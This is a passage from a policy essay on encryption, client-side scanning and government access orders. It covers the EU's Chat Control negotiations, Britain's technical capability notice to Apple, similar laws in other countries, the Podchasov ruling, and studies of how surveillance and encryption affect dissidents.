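Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, the GCHQ directors behind the silent participant proposal, replied in July 2022 with *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. Levy and Robinson (2022) complained that the debate had treated a complicated crime as if it involved only offenders swapping known pictures. They divided it into seven kinds of harm, including grooming, live-streamed abuse, teenagers exchanging pictures of themselves, and people passing on an abuse image in disgust or as a joke. A safeguard that fails against one may work against another. Offenders who trade pictures will use a modified app with the scanner removed, but a child talking to a groomer almost certainly won't.

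They proposed that child-protection organisations around the world agree on a single list, so that officials could not secretly expand it. Cryptographic proofs would let the public confirm that these organisations had approved the list, and auditors could examine its contents in private. This works well against secret additions, but less well against a government that passes a law requiring a second list or refuses to let Apple sell phones without one.

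Another of their ideas, which avoids most of these problems, is a language model on the child's phone that would look for signs of grooming, warn the child and suggest reporting the conversation. Nothing would leave the phone unless the child chose to send it, so protection would depend on the user's consent. Phones with AI assistants that read messages could already run such a model. Apple built something similar for nude pictures in its Messages app. A reader quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* pointed out that this feature protects children from nudity but does not catch adults who share abuse images.

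The strongest evidence on the child-protection side is that companies send fewer reports of suspected child sexual exploitation when they cannot scan messages or stop scanning them. In 2021 Facebook sent NCMEC about 22 million reports. WhatsApp, which belonged to the same company but used end-to-end encryption, sent about 1.4 million, based on what it could still see, such as profile pictures and user complaints. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU in December 2020 because of privacy rules, and NCMEC said that reports concerning the EU fell by 58 percent in the next 18 weeks.

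Meta began turning on end-to-end encryption by default in Messenger in December 2023. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 36.2 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation that year and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from a new system that let companies combine related reports. After adjusting for this, NCMEC counted 29.2 million incidents in 2024, still about a fifth fewer than in 2023. One would expect such a drop if a large service could no longer search its users' messages, though encryption was probably not the only cause.

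It is much harder to say how many children this left unprotected. Levy and Robinson warned that the worldwide total, 29.4 million in 2021, says little without context, because viral sharing seems to account for much of it. Their figures for Britain in the same year are more useful:

| Britain, 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received from NCMEC | 102,842 |
| Reports passed to local police | 20,038 |
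| People arrested or interviewed voluntarily over child abuse offences | over 6,500 |
| Children safeguarded | over 8,700 |

They admitted that they could not link particular reports to convictions, and some of the arrests would have happened anyway. But even if only a minority depended on scanning, losing those arrests would be serious for the children concerned, and critics of scanning should not dismiss it. Metadata would not replace the missing evidence. Levy and Robinson pointed out that police would have only a tip that an AI system had flagged somebody as probably doing something wrong, with nothing to show a judge. "Bugs in Our Pockets" suggested a less flattering motive for encryption: a company that cannot see its users' messages needs fewer moderators, and Facebook employed 15,000 of them.

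### Ten billion images a day

Scanning for new images has a further problem because the crime is rare. The numbers in this example are invented but not absurd for a large service.

Suppose people send 10 billion images a day, of which 10,000, or one in a million, are illegal. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones would flag 9,000 illegal images and about 10 million innocent ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be right. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each flag, the company would need nearly 3,500 people working eight hours a day to look through users' private images.

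For half the flags to be right, the classifier would have to be much better, wrongly flagging fewer than one innocent image in a million. The company could reduce false flags by raising the score needed to flag an image, but the classifier would then miss more illegal images.

Matching known images gives different results because it is a narrower task. A classifier has to determine whether a picture is of a certain kind, and a photo of a toddler in the bath may look much like an illegal one. A hash match only checks whether a picture is nearly identical to one on a list. At the rate Apple reported, three false matches in 100 million, scanning 10 billion images a day would produce about 300 false flags a day. Suppose half of the 10,000 illegal images were on the list and matching caught 90 percent of those. That would add 4,500 correct flags, so about 94 percent of all flags would be correct,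 even without a threshold of 30 matches. The 5,000 illegal images not on the list, including any that show abuse nobody knows about yet, would go unnoticed.

Errors of the first kind happen. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google had flagged photos a San Francisco father had taken of his toddler's swollen groin to show a doctor. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account. A human reviewer had looked at the photos but did not prevent the mistake.

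### The European regulation

The EU has argued about this scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that opponents call Chat Control. It would have let a court or an independent authority order a service to search everybody's messages for known abuse images, new ones and grooming, even if the service used end-to-end encryption. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible, compared this to a sniffer dog that finds drugs without opening the bag, according to Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control*, a post on a Swedish campaign blog. The comparison does not work, because a scanner cannot detect such content in a properly encrypted message and would have to check the message on the sender's device before it was encrypted.

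The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree to a regulation. In November 2023 Parliament voted to limit searches to suspects, with a judge's approval, and to exempt encrypted messages. On 26 November 2025 the governments agreed to drop compulsory scanning and let companies scan voluntarily. Opponents quoted by Tsai argued that the text would still reward companies that scanned and penalise those that did not.

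A 2021 law had already temporarily exempted voluntary scanning from the EU's privacy rules, and in 2026 Parliament had to decide whether to extend the exemption. In March, Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote, and the extension failed. The exemption ended in April, but some large companies kept scanning without it, as Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*.

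In July the members present voted 314 to 276 against reviving the exemption, but it passed anyway. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, attributes this to a procedural manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. The governments adopted it later that month. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) noted that end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remained exempt. The new interim law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, is valid until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social network Yubo scan under these rules.

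Negotiators were meanwhile working on the permanent regulation. Documents that Meister published in June recorded a provisional agreement to exclude encrypted content. This would have been a large victory for the opponents of client-side scanning, since the Commission had begun by proposing the reverse. What remained was a dispute about messages that companies can read:

| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, late 2026 | Council majority, late 2026 |
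|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies scan? | Yes, if ordered | Yes, if ordered | No, but they may |
| Whose messages? | All users of the service | Specific suspects | Potentially all users |
| Which material? | Known, new and grooming | Known only | Governments disagree |
| Who approves? | A court or independent authority | A judge | The company decides |

### Voluntary scanning and the judge

The governments and Parliament each have a good objection to the other's plan. The governments doubted that Parliament's plan would help much, because police who already have a suspect can get the data from the company and search it themselves. The purpose of scanning is to find people nobody suspects. Parliament objects on legal grounds. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said any law permitting mass surveillance would fail in court. The Council's own lawyers largely agree. They also objected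 to the voluntary plan, because it still involved a general search of private communications, though they saw no problem with scanning public posts.

The scanning is also "voluntary" only for the company. People whose messages Google or Meta scans can't refuse, except by using another service. Companies have scanned messages for years without the abuses that critics predict for client-side scanning. But a permanent law would let them do so without the user's consent and without any suspicion of the person searched.

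*歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), from the Chinese edition of the anoni.net digest, describes a German diplomatic cable of 18 November showing wide disagreement among the governments. At least nine wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, while others would have allowed searches only for images, or only for known ones. France regarded the exclusion of encrypted content as a concession it had already made to Parliament, and would not give up searches for grooming. Spain said that its civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty kept some companies from scanning throughout the EU. If the TikTok videos were posted publicly, they are a poor argument for searching private messages, since even the Council's lawyers accept the scanning of public content.

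Ireland, which chaired the Council, wanted to finish negotiations at talks planned for 8 December. According to the cable, it considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of their parties, though it denied having contacted them. An Irish proposal that leaked on 1 December then reopened the question of encryption. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported the German Bar Association's warning that the proposal removed the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, which might allow companies to scan on the device. Fazi (2026), in *The EU is sneaking mass surveillance through the backdoor*, a hostile opinion column, gave a slightly different account, in which the leaked deal would still exclude encrypted messages but would not rule out client-side scanning, and would let an administrative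 authority order a company to scan all its users' messages without going to a court.

On either account, nobody would force Signal to build a scanner. But the difference between an explicit exclusion and silence still matters, because a company under pressure to show that it protects children could scan messages on the device and still call them end-to-end encrypted.

Both sides campaigned in the last week. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 security and privacy scientists asked the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reported that the IWF had told the Irish government that children's safety online was at risk unless it reached agreement "without delay". The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a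 new negotiating mandate. Reuter's report that afternoon confirmed the meeting but gave no result, and called agreement by 8 December far from certain.

If the talks fail, companies can continue to scan unencrypted messages until April 2028. From 1 February 2027 they must publish their number of matches, error rates and false positives, and the Commission is due to evaluate the interim law a year later, according to Alexandersson. Those figures would show how far the problem of false positives in scanning for rare crimes affects real services. A deal in December 2026 would make the scanning permanent before the figures were published.

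## Orders that make companies keep access, 2016 to 2026

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the Home Secretary secretly order an individual company to keep its customers' data readable. The order is called a technical capability notice, and it can be given to almost any company that carries or stores messages for people in Britain. The law already existed when the EU began arguing in public about its scanning rules, a debate that went on for more than four years.

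### How a notice works

A technical capability notice goes to a company in advance and requires it to be ready to carry out warrants when they arrive. The official guide, *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), sets out the procedure:

1. The Home Office consults the company about the cost, feasibility and design of what it wants.
2. The Home Secretary decides whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the number of users and the public interest in secure systems.
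3. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the decision. The judge mainly checks that it was lawful and reasonable and does not decide the matter afresh. If the judge refuses, the Home Secretary can try the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose refusal is final.
4. The company must comply by a set date, and the government contributes to its costs. The company can ask for a review, which normally takes up to 180 days. Meanwhile it need not build anything new, but it must not make changes that reduce its existing ability to help.
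5. The notice expires after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it with a judge's approval.

A notice can cover the "removal" of encryption. According to the code, this may mean that the company keeps the ability to decrypt data when a warrant arrives, without turning encryption off for everyone. The duty applies only where compliance is reasonably practicable, and only to encryption that the company or its contractor applied. If a user encrypts a file with a separate program before uploading it, the storage company does not have to remove that encryption.

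A company that offers end-to-end encryption cannot decrypt what its customers have already stored, but it could redesign the service to give itself a key in future. The most important question about the power is whether such a redesign is "reasonably practicable", and under the code the answer depends on each company's circumstances.

The Home Secretary can give a notice to a foreign company and require it to act abroad. The Act lets the government enforce such a notice in a British court if it concerns interception or metadata, but not if it concerns only hacking. In practice, a British injunction is a much greater threat to Apple than to a company with no office, customers or money in Britain.

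Nobody at the company may, without the Home Secretary's permission, reveal that a notice exists. The official reason is that criminals would switch services if they knew which ones the police could read. In March 2025 Apple and Google told American lawmakers that they could not say whether they had received a notice.

Amendments passed in 2024 added the notification notice, an order that requires a company to tell the government before it changes a service in a way that would affect surveillance. Extra encryption might count as such a change, but an ordinary security fix does not. The government cannot use this notice to block the change, but it gains time to prepare a technical capability notice, which might block it.

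### Advanced Data Protection

iCloud encrypts everything it stores, but by default Apple holds the keys to much of it, including phone backups, photos, notes and files. Passwords, health records and some other kinds of data, Apple counts 15 in all, are end-to-end encrypted for everyone. A default backup can also contain the key to the owner's stored messages.

Apple announced Advanced Data Protection (ADP) in December 2022, when it dropped photo scanning. ADP closes most of this gap for anyone who turns it on, because the keys to backups, photos, notes and files then stay on the owner's devices. Apple still holds the keys to email, contacts and calendars. Before turning ADP on, owners have to choose a trusted contact or save a recovery key, because Apple cannot help if they lose access to their accounts.

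On 7 February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple to keep access to the iCloud data of users anywhere in the world. Two weeks later Apple stopped new British users from turning on Advanced Data Protection (ADP). Existing users would have to turn it off themselves to keep their accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline by late November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple did not mention any such order, and said it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would.

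Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the judges refused in April 2025. They later told both sides to agree on "assumed facts" so that lawyers could argue the law in public without the government admitting anything.

Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* (2025) described those facts, which were assumed and are not findings. On this account, the notice applied to iCloud users in every country, whether or not they used ADP. It did not allow bulk collection, and the authorities would still need a warrant, although a "thematic" warrant can cover several people in a single investigation. Bernard Keenan, a surveillance law specialist at University College London, still thought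 it was "pretty easy to infer the terms of the order" from the assumed facts.

If the assumed facts were right, Apple could not have satisfied the notice by withdrawing ADP from Britain. Apple argued that the order prevented it from offering the feature anywhere.

### Washington objects

President Trump compared Britain's demand to "something that you hear about with China". Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. On 19 August 2025 she announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into the encrypted data of American citizens.

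Her statement did not mention British citizens. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, and that American officials were no longer pressing the Home Office to back down. The order reportedly covered only British users. Five days later the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". Apple and the Home Office had both agreed to the dismissal, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* (2025). Keenan suggested that Apple might have doubted it could beat the narrower order, but Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

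By law, a Judicial Commissioner must have approved the first notice. If the notice covered every iCloud user in the world, that approval did not narrow it, but pressure from the US government apparently did. Americans got their protection back because their government was powerful enough to press the British government for it, while Britons had no comparable ally. Privacy International, the campaign group Liberty and two individuals brought their own challenge in 2025, but it had not reached a full hearing by December 2026.

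### The ruling of 19 November 2026

The Home Office continued to "neither confirm nor deny" that it had given Apple a notice. In February 2026 the ICO, Britain's information regulator, ruled that the Home Office could give that answer to a freedom of information request. The tribunal had to decide whether the Home Office could also give it in court.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice and found that saying so publicly would not damage national security. This was a bold step. Under the tribunal's earlier ruling, the judges had to accept the Home Secretary's assessment of such damage unless it was irrational or legally flawed, as Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains. They therefore looked closely at her evidence.

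Her witness said that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice. But *The Times* had cited Home Office sources who confirmed it, and the *Financial Times* had quoted British officials on the dispute with Washington. The Home Office said it had investigated and identified no source, but gave no details. The judges concluded that ministers, senior officials or their advisers had authorised the briefings. The government had also let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general, and it offered no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" about the notice.

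The tribunal did not decide whether the notice is lawful. It kept the notice's contents secret and will decide later which details the public may see. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, two of which the tribunal can hear entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside Britain. The other, which could affect far more companies, is whether the government can use a notice to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on that ground, the government could probably still demand data for which Apple holds the keys, but it could not stop Apple from selling a service for which Apple holds no keys.

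The ruling does little for the customers of other companies. The judges relied on leaks, official briefings and public comments by American politicians, and Apple had made the effect of the notice visible by withdrawing a well-known feature. If a smaller company quietly changed its software, its customers would have no evidence to take to the tribunal. Whether abuse can be detected under the British system depends heavily on inspectors whose work the public cannot see.

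### The government's defence

Once the tribunal had confirmed the notice, the government could defend it more openly. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson, who said that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or parcel and that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson argued that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals should not be beyond the law's reach. The spokesperson also said that the government has no direct access to a company's systems, that Apple had been lawfully helping the police for years, and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". In the spokesperson's view, decisions about public safety belonged to elected governments and independent judges, not "the boardrooms of technology companies".

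The British government has a better case than the FBI had against Apple in 2016, when the FBI relied on a law from 1789. Parliament debated and approved the British power, a judge approves each notice, and the authorities need a separate warrant to read anybody's data. Until the end of 2022 they could ask Apple for any suspect's iCloud backup. Apple then introduced Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting that ended this access for anyone who turned it on. British users without ADP still have the same default protection as most iCloud users elsewhere.

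Companies that must maintain whatever access they happen to have cannot adopt a safer design when one becomes available. Apple originally kept the keys to backups because that was the ordinary way to build such a service and it let Apple help customers who forgot their passwords. People who cared enough to turn on ADP now lose its protection. Some of them are criminals, but others are journalists, lawyers or people with a violent former partner. Anyone who breaks into Apple's servers can now reach data that ADP would have protected. The American telephone companies that Chinese hackers broke into in 2024 had also kept access for lawful purposes.

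### Four other approaches

Other governments have also put duties on companies, but have asked for different things:

| | What a company may have to do | Limit that protects encryption | Who gives the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Keep the ability to decrypt data it encrypted itself | Must be proportionate and reasonably practicable | Home Secretary, with a judge's approval |
| Australia, 2018 Act | Build a new means of helping the authorities | No "systemic weakness" | Attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval |
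| India, 2021 rules | Identify the first sender of a message | Need not reveal the message's contents | A court or a senior official |
| Canada, Bill C-2 as introduced in 2025 | Develop and maintain means of access | No "systemic vulnerability" | Cabinet by regulation, or a minister by secret order |
| Russia, 2016 law | Store messages and supply the means to decrypt them | None | The security service, the FSB |

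Australia's Assistance and Access Act sets the clearest limit on these orders. An order may not make a company build a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, which expressly rules out a new ability to decrypt. An order to give up end-to-end encryption, as Apple in effect did for new users in Britain, would probably be unlawful in Australia. But the Act permits a weakness "selectively introduced" into technology connected with a particular person. It is unclear whether that would allow something like GCHQ's silent participant, which might require a change to everybody's app. A company that thinks an order goes too far can have a technical expert and a retired judge assess it. Australia's rule is better than Britain's, but the check on whoever applies it is weaker because no judge has to approve an order beforehand.

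The Canadian bill borrowed the Australian idea of excusing companies from any requirement that introduced a systemic vulnerability, but it would have let the government define that term later by regulation. The limit on the government's power would then have depended on the government's own definition. In October 2025 the government introduced a narrower border bill, C-12, without these powers.

India requires messaging services with more than five million registered users in the country to be able to identify who first sent a message, but not to hand over anyone's messages. The rule covers serious offences such as threats to public order, rape and child abuse. If a false rumour starts a riot, for example, police who have a copy of the message could ask who sent it first. Because a service can't predict which messages police will ask about, it would have to make all of them traceable. Indian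 officials have suggested storing a hash of each message, so that the company could later look up the earliest account to send a message with the same hash. With an ordinary hash, anyone could defeat this by adding a space to the message, and someone who copied a rumour from another app would look like its author. WhatsApp sued over the rule in 2021, and in 2024 its lawyer told the Delhi High Court that it would leave India if it had to break its encryption.

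The Indian rule is less intrusive than the British one in that the police learn only a name, but it goes further in whom it covers. It would require a record of who wrote what for hundreds of millions of people whom nobody suspects, while a British notice leads to data about a person named in a warrant.

### Telegram and the European Court of Human Rights

Under Russia's 2016 law, messaging services had to store the contents of all users' messages for six months and metadata for a year, and give the security services whatever they needed to decrypt the messages. In July 2017 the FSB ordered Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram can read its ordinary chats, but its optional "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted. Telegram refused the order, saying it could not open the six users' secret chats without weakening the encryption for everyone. A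 Moscow court fined Telegram, and in April 2018 another court ordered internet companies to block it. The block worked so badly that the authorities lifted it two years later.

Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, argued that the order threatened his own privacy. After Russian courts rejected his complaint, he took it to the European Court of Human Rights. In February 2024, the court unanimously found in *Podchasov v. Russia* that Russia had violated his right to respect for private life and correspondence.

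The court held that storing everybody's messages interfered with their privacy, whether or not an official read them. It accepted that opening secret chats would affect all users, including those who threatened nobody, and that criminals might exploit the resulting weakness. It also noted that the police had other ways to investigate without weakening everyone's protection. The court therefore found that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages risked forcing companies to "weaken the encryption mechanism for all users" and was out of proportion to Russia's aims.

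This is the strongest judicial support so far for the argument of "Keys Under Doormats", and Apple's lawyers will presumably use it. Britain is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and its courts must take Strasbourg's rulings into account. But the government could distinguish the case on the grounds that the Russian law combined the duty to decrypt with mass storage and poor safeguards, while a British notice needs a judge's approval. The Strasbourg judges also wrote only that weakening encryption would "apparently" allow general surveillance, and they did not compare rival designs. They might take a different view of a scheme like Ozzie's, which would open one seized phone at a time.

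The ruling also concerned a company that had kept its encryption and refused to break it, whereas Apple responded to its notice by no longer offering the protection to new British customers. The court did not decide whether a government violates customers' rights when its order leads a company to withdraw an encryption feature instead of weakening it. The court could also do little for Podchasov. Russia had left the European Convention in 2022, and although the court could still judge earlier events, Russia had already said it would not comply with new rulings.

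Telegram could refuse partly because its people and servers were outside Russia. A company with offices and sales in a country has more to lose, and it can usually satisfy that country's government by offering its customers less. In mainland China, a local company runs iCloud and stores the data inside the country. In Britain, iPhone buyers can't turn on the setting, available in France, that stops Apple from reading their backups. They can still encrypt their files with a separate program before uploading them, but that takes the kind of effort that kept most people away from PGP.

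## What encryption has done for dissidents

Almost nine years before the Strasbourg court ruled for Podchasov, David Kaye, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, made a broader argument for encryption to the Human Rights Council. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, Kaye (2015) argued that people cannot freely form opinions, or seek the facts behind them, if they expect the authorities to monitor them. Encryption and anonymity give them a "zone of privacy" in which to do both. A government that restricts these tools therefore restricts free expression, and must show that the restriction is lawful, necessary and no broader than it has to be.

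Kaye thought bans and backdoors would almost always fail this test because they affect everybody, and he considered key escrow a serious threat too. He would let a judge order the decryption of a particular suspect's messages if less intrusive methods were unavailable. He accepted that criminals and terrorists use encryption, but said governments had generally not identified cases in which restricting it had been necessary. That was a fair complaint in 2015, though governments could now answer it better by citing the American wiretap figures for 2025.

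He also reports that Ethiopian prosecutors of a group of bloggers called Zone 9 had suggested that training in secure communication was itself evidence of a crime. Using encryption can therefore draw attention to a person. He adds that the UN's own human rights staff in Geneva had no end-to-end encrypted email, which made it hard for people in danger to write to them safely.

Kaye made a legal argument and did not try to measure whether encryption keeps anyone out of prison. That depends partly on how a state finds its opponents:

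| What the state does | What end-to-end encryption does about it |
|---|---|
| Copies traffic from a cable or phone network | Hides the content, but not who is connected and when |
| Orders the messaging company to hand over messages | Leaves the company with only metadata to give |
| Blocks the app | Nothing, though a VPN may get around the block |
| Seizes a phone and makes its owner unlock it | Nothing, unless the owner has already deleted the messages |
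| Puts an informer in the group chat | Nothing |
| Checks train bookings, hotel registers and street cameras | Nothing |

Encryption works against the first two methods, which let a state read many people's messages with few staff. Seizing phones and recruiting informers takes more staff, and the state has to choose its targets, so it can watch fewer people if it has to rely on these methods. But it can also track people through train bookings and cameras, which need few staff and cover everybody.

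### What states do with what they learn

Hiding from surveillance matters mainly because surveillance helps governments repress people. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argued that a dictator struggles to identify his committed opponents because they have every reason to keep quiet, so he buys off the whole population with welfare and other public goods. With better surveillance, he can arrest those opponents and spend less on everyone else.

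Xu tested this in China, where the police introduced a system called the Golden Shield in some places earlier than in others. It linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations, and it monitored websites. He compared changes in spending in counties that had finished the first phase by 2005 with changes in those that had not. Security spending rose by roughly 4 to 12 percent more in the early counties, and the system reduced welfare spending. A second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, where the number of political prisoners almost doubled relative to other counties.

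That doubling amounts to only about one extra known prisoner a year for every ten counties, and it is based on a list of 4,531 detentions that must have missed many others. By 2017 the gap between the two groups of counties had closed. Xu suggested that the police might have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but he could not tell which.

The study supports Kaye's assumption that information makes repression easier, but it gives less reason to think encryption is the remedy. When someone on the police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted local officers, who went to stop them, and an encrypted phone would not have hidden the booking.

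The Syrian government controlled internet access during the civil war. Anita Gohdes used software to sort tens of thousands of records of killings by the regime into those aimed at particular people and those that were not. In early results, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one in four killings was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) attributed the difference to the intelligence a state can gather when people are online. A shutdown hinders the opposition but also leaves the state knowing less about whom to attack.

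The regime also tended to cut the internet where it was fighting for control, so the fighting may explain part of the difference. Still, Gohdes's explanation implies that if encryption keeps the secret police from learning the organisers' names, the army may shell the neighbourhood instead. But she measured internet access, not encryption, and neither of her cases covers a town that is online but whose messages the state can't read.

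Surveillance also harms people who are never arrested. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares places near internal borders in East Germany where the density of spies for the Stasi, the secret police, differed. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on places trusted one another and public institutions less, had lower incomes and were less likely to be self-employed. Encryption would not have stopped these spies, because people let them into their lives. A state that loses access to messages may recruit more informers, which is expensive for the state and, on this evidence, harmful to the wider population.

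### Who wants to get around the censor?

Kaye also expected encryption to help people reach censored information. China blocks many foreign websites, and an encrypted connection to a server abroad gets around the block. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people get this access free. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already had a tool for making such connections. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest a premium tool, worth $25 a month, for 18 months.

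Only 55 percent of the students who received access alone activated it, even after repeated reminders. By comparison, 86 percent of those who won a free account with a video service activated it within a week. Fewer than 5 percent of the tool's active users regularly read foreign news.

Some students also received four months of encouragement. Newsletters about foreign news sites had little effect. The students were then offered quizzes that paid $2.50 for an answer found on the front page of *The New York Times*' Chinese edition, and average reading among those who had activated the tool rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. Much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped, and about 23 percent of these students later paid to keep the tool. They became more sceptical of the government but were no more likely to plan to protest. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship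 in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford, reports that they were also 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad.

Chen and Yang concluded that the students had underestimated the value of foreign news, and that fear was probably not the main obstacle. They noted that most participants had used the tool for pornography despite knowing that the researchers logged their activity. This only partly rules out fear, since a student might risk embarrassment but not a police file. The students were also young, educated and in the capital, and the experiment ended in 2017. Still, the experiment is good evidence against the idea that people will rush to political information as soon as the technology lets them.

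In freer countries, knowing that someone may be watching can also change what people read. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. The average fell by about a fifth after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Penney then tested for a sudden break in the trend, leaving out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. Visits to the remaining articles dropped immediately by just under 25 percent, and their earlier growth turned into a decline.

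Penney had no true control group, because the news could have affected everyone, so other causes are possible, though he did compare the articles with others less likely to worry readers. The effect is plausible, and encryption can address part of its cause. Wikipedia began encrypting all its pages by default in 2015, so anyone tapping the line can see that a person is visiting Wikipedia but not which article they are reading. For the same reason, a censor can no longer easily block a single article. Turkey blocked the whole site from 2017 to 2020.

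Newer research has mostly continued to study surveillance. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan found that digital surveillance makes people in China more obedient in everyday matters, but the effect weakens as they get used to it. Using a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, *Knowing Is Disturbing* found that learning how digital control works made people feel slightly more negative and much less positive.

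None of these studies compared dissidents who used end-to-end encrypted messaging with similar people who did not, so there is little direct evidence that it protects them. A good comparison would be difficult because the people in most danger are the most likely to use encryption, and there is no record of the arrests it prevented. The other evidence comes from the experience of particular countries and from indirect findings that repressive states benefit from information they can read.

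### Hong Kong and Belarus

Two of the best-known protest movements organised by messaging app made little use of end-to-end encryption. In Hong Kong in 2019, people protesting against a bill to allow extradition to mainland China used Telegram groups, some with tens of thousands of members. Telegram's end-to-end encrypted "secret chats" are limited to two people, so the groups were not encrypted in this way. They still gave some protection because Telegram was a foreign company and members could hide their names and phone numbers.

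A police officer could join a group of that size like anybody else. In June, police arrested Ivan Ip, a 22-year-old who helped run a large group, at his home. He said they demanded that he unlock his phone. In August, local engineers found a way to uncover members' hidden phone numbers. Someone could save thousands of consecutive numbers as contacts, and Telegram would show which belonged to members of a public group. The police could then ask a phone company for the owners' names. Telegram soon added a setting to prevent this.

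Police also obtained warrants covering 3,721 phones between June and November 2019, according to the government. Police arrested more than 10,000 people over the protests, which largely ended after Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020. Messaging apps had helped protesters move around the city faster than the police, but the apps could not protect them once police had their phones.

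In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko claimed about 80 percent of the vote in the presidential election of 9 August 2020. The authorities cut off most of the internet for three days as protests began. Telegram still worked intermittently, and a channel called Nexta told people where to gather and published videos of police violence. The channel soon had about two million subscribers in a country of fewer than ten million.

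A channel is a broadcast, so encryption could not have hidden what Nexta published. Working from Poland protected its editors, but its readers were easier to reach. Police detained almost 7,000 people in the first few days and searched phones to see which channels people followed. Courts later labelled Nexta and many other channels extremist, which made merely subscribing to them an offence. In May 2021 Belarus forced down an airliner flying over its territory and arrested Nexta's former editor, Roman Protasevich, who was on board.

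Lukashenko stayed in power. The movement had plenty of ways to communicate, but it could not get the police and army to change sides. End-to-end encryption might have protected some of the private planning behind the protests, though a public call for a march has to be readable by anyone, including the police.

### Russia's replacement for foreign messengers

Russia failed to block Telegram in 2018. When it tried again, it offered people a replacement called Max, a messaging app made by VK, a large Russian social media company. Since September 2025, the government has required every new phone and tablet to come with Max. InterSecLab's technical study *The Max Messenger* (2026) says that Russia blocked Signal in August 2024 and WhatsApp in February 2026, and began mass blocking of Telegram the next month. People increasingly need Max for public services, even to enrol a child in school.

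Russia's state-backed messenger, Max, also costs less to use. In July 2026 the big mobile carriers stopped charging for the data it uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

Max is hard to study because it wraps its own protocol in Russian state cryptography and shuts down when it detects analysis tools. Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils individual* (2026) describes how researchers therefore ran real accounts for nine weeks, intercepted data inside the app before it was encrypted, and checked what they saw against the code. They found no end-to-end encryption. They also found that VK can change what the app does for one account or a whole group without an update or notice to the user. For example, VK can switch on VPN detection or voice message transcription, according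 to The Moscow Times' *VK может удаленно включать слежку за пользователями Max* (2026).

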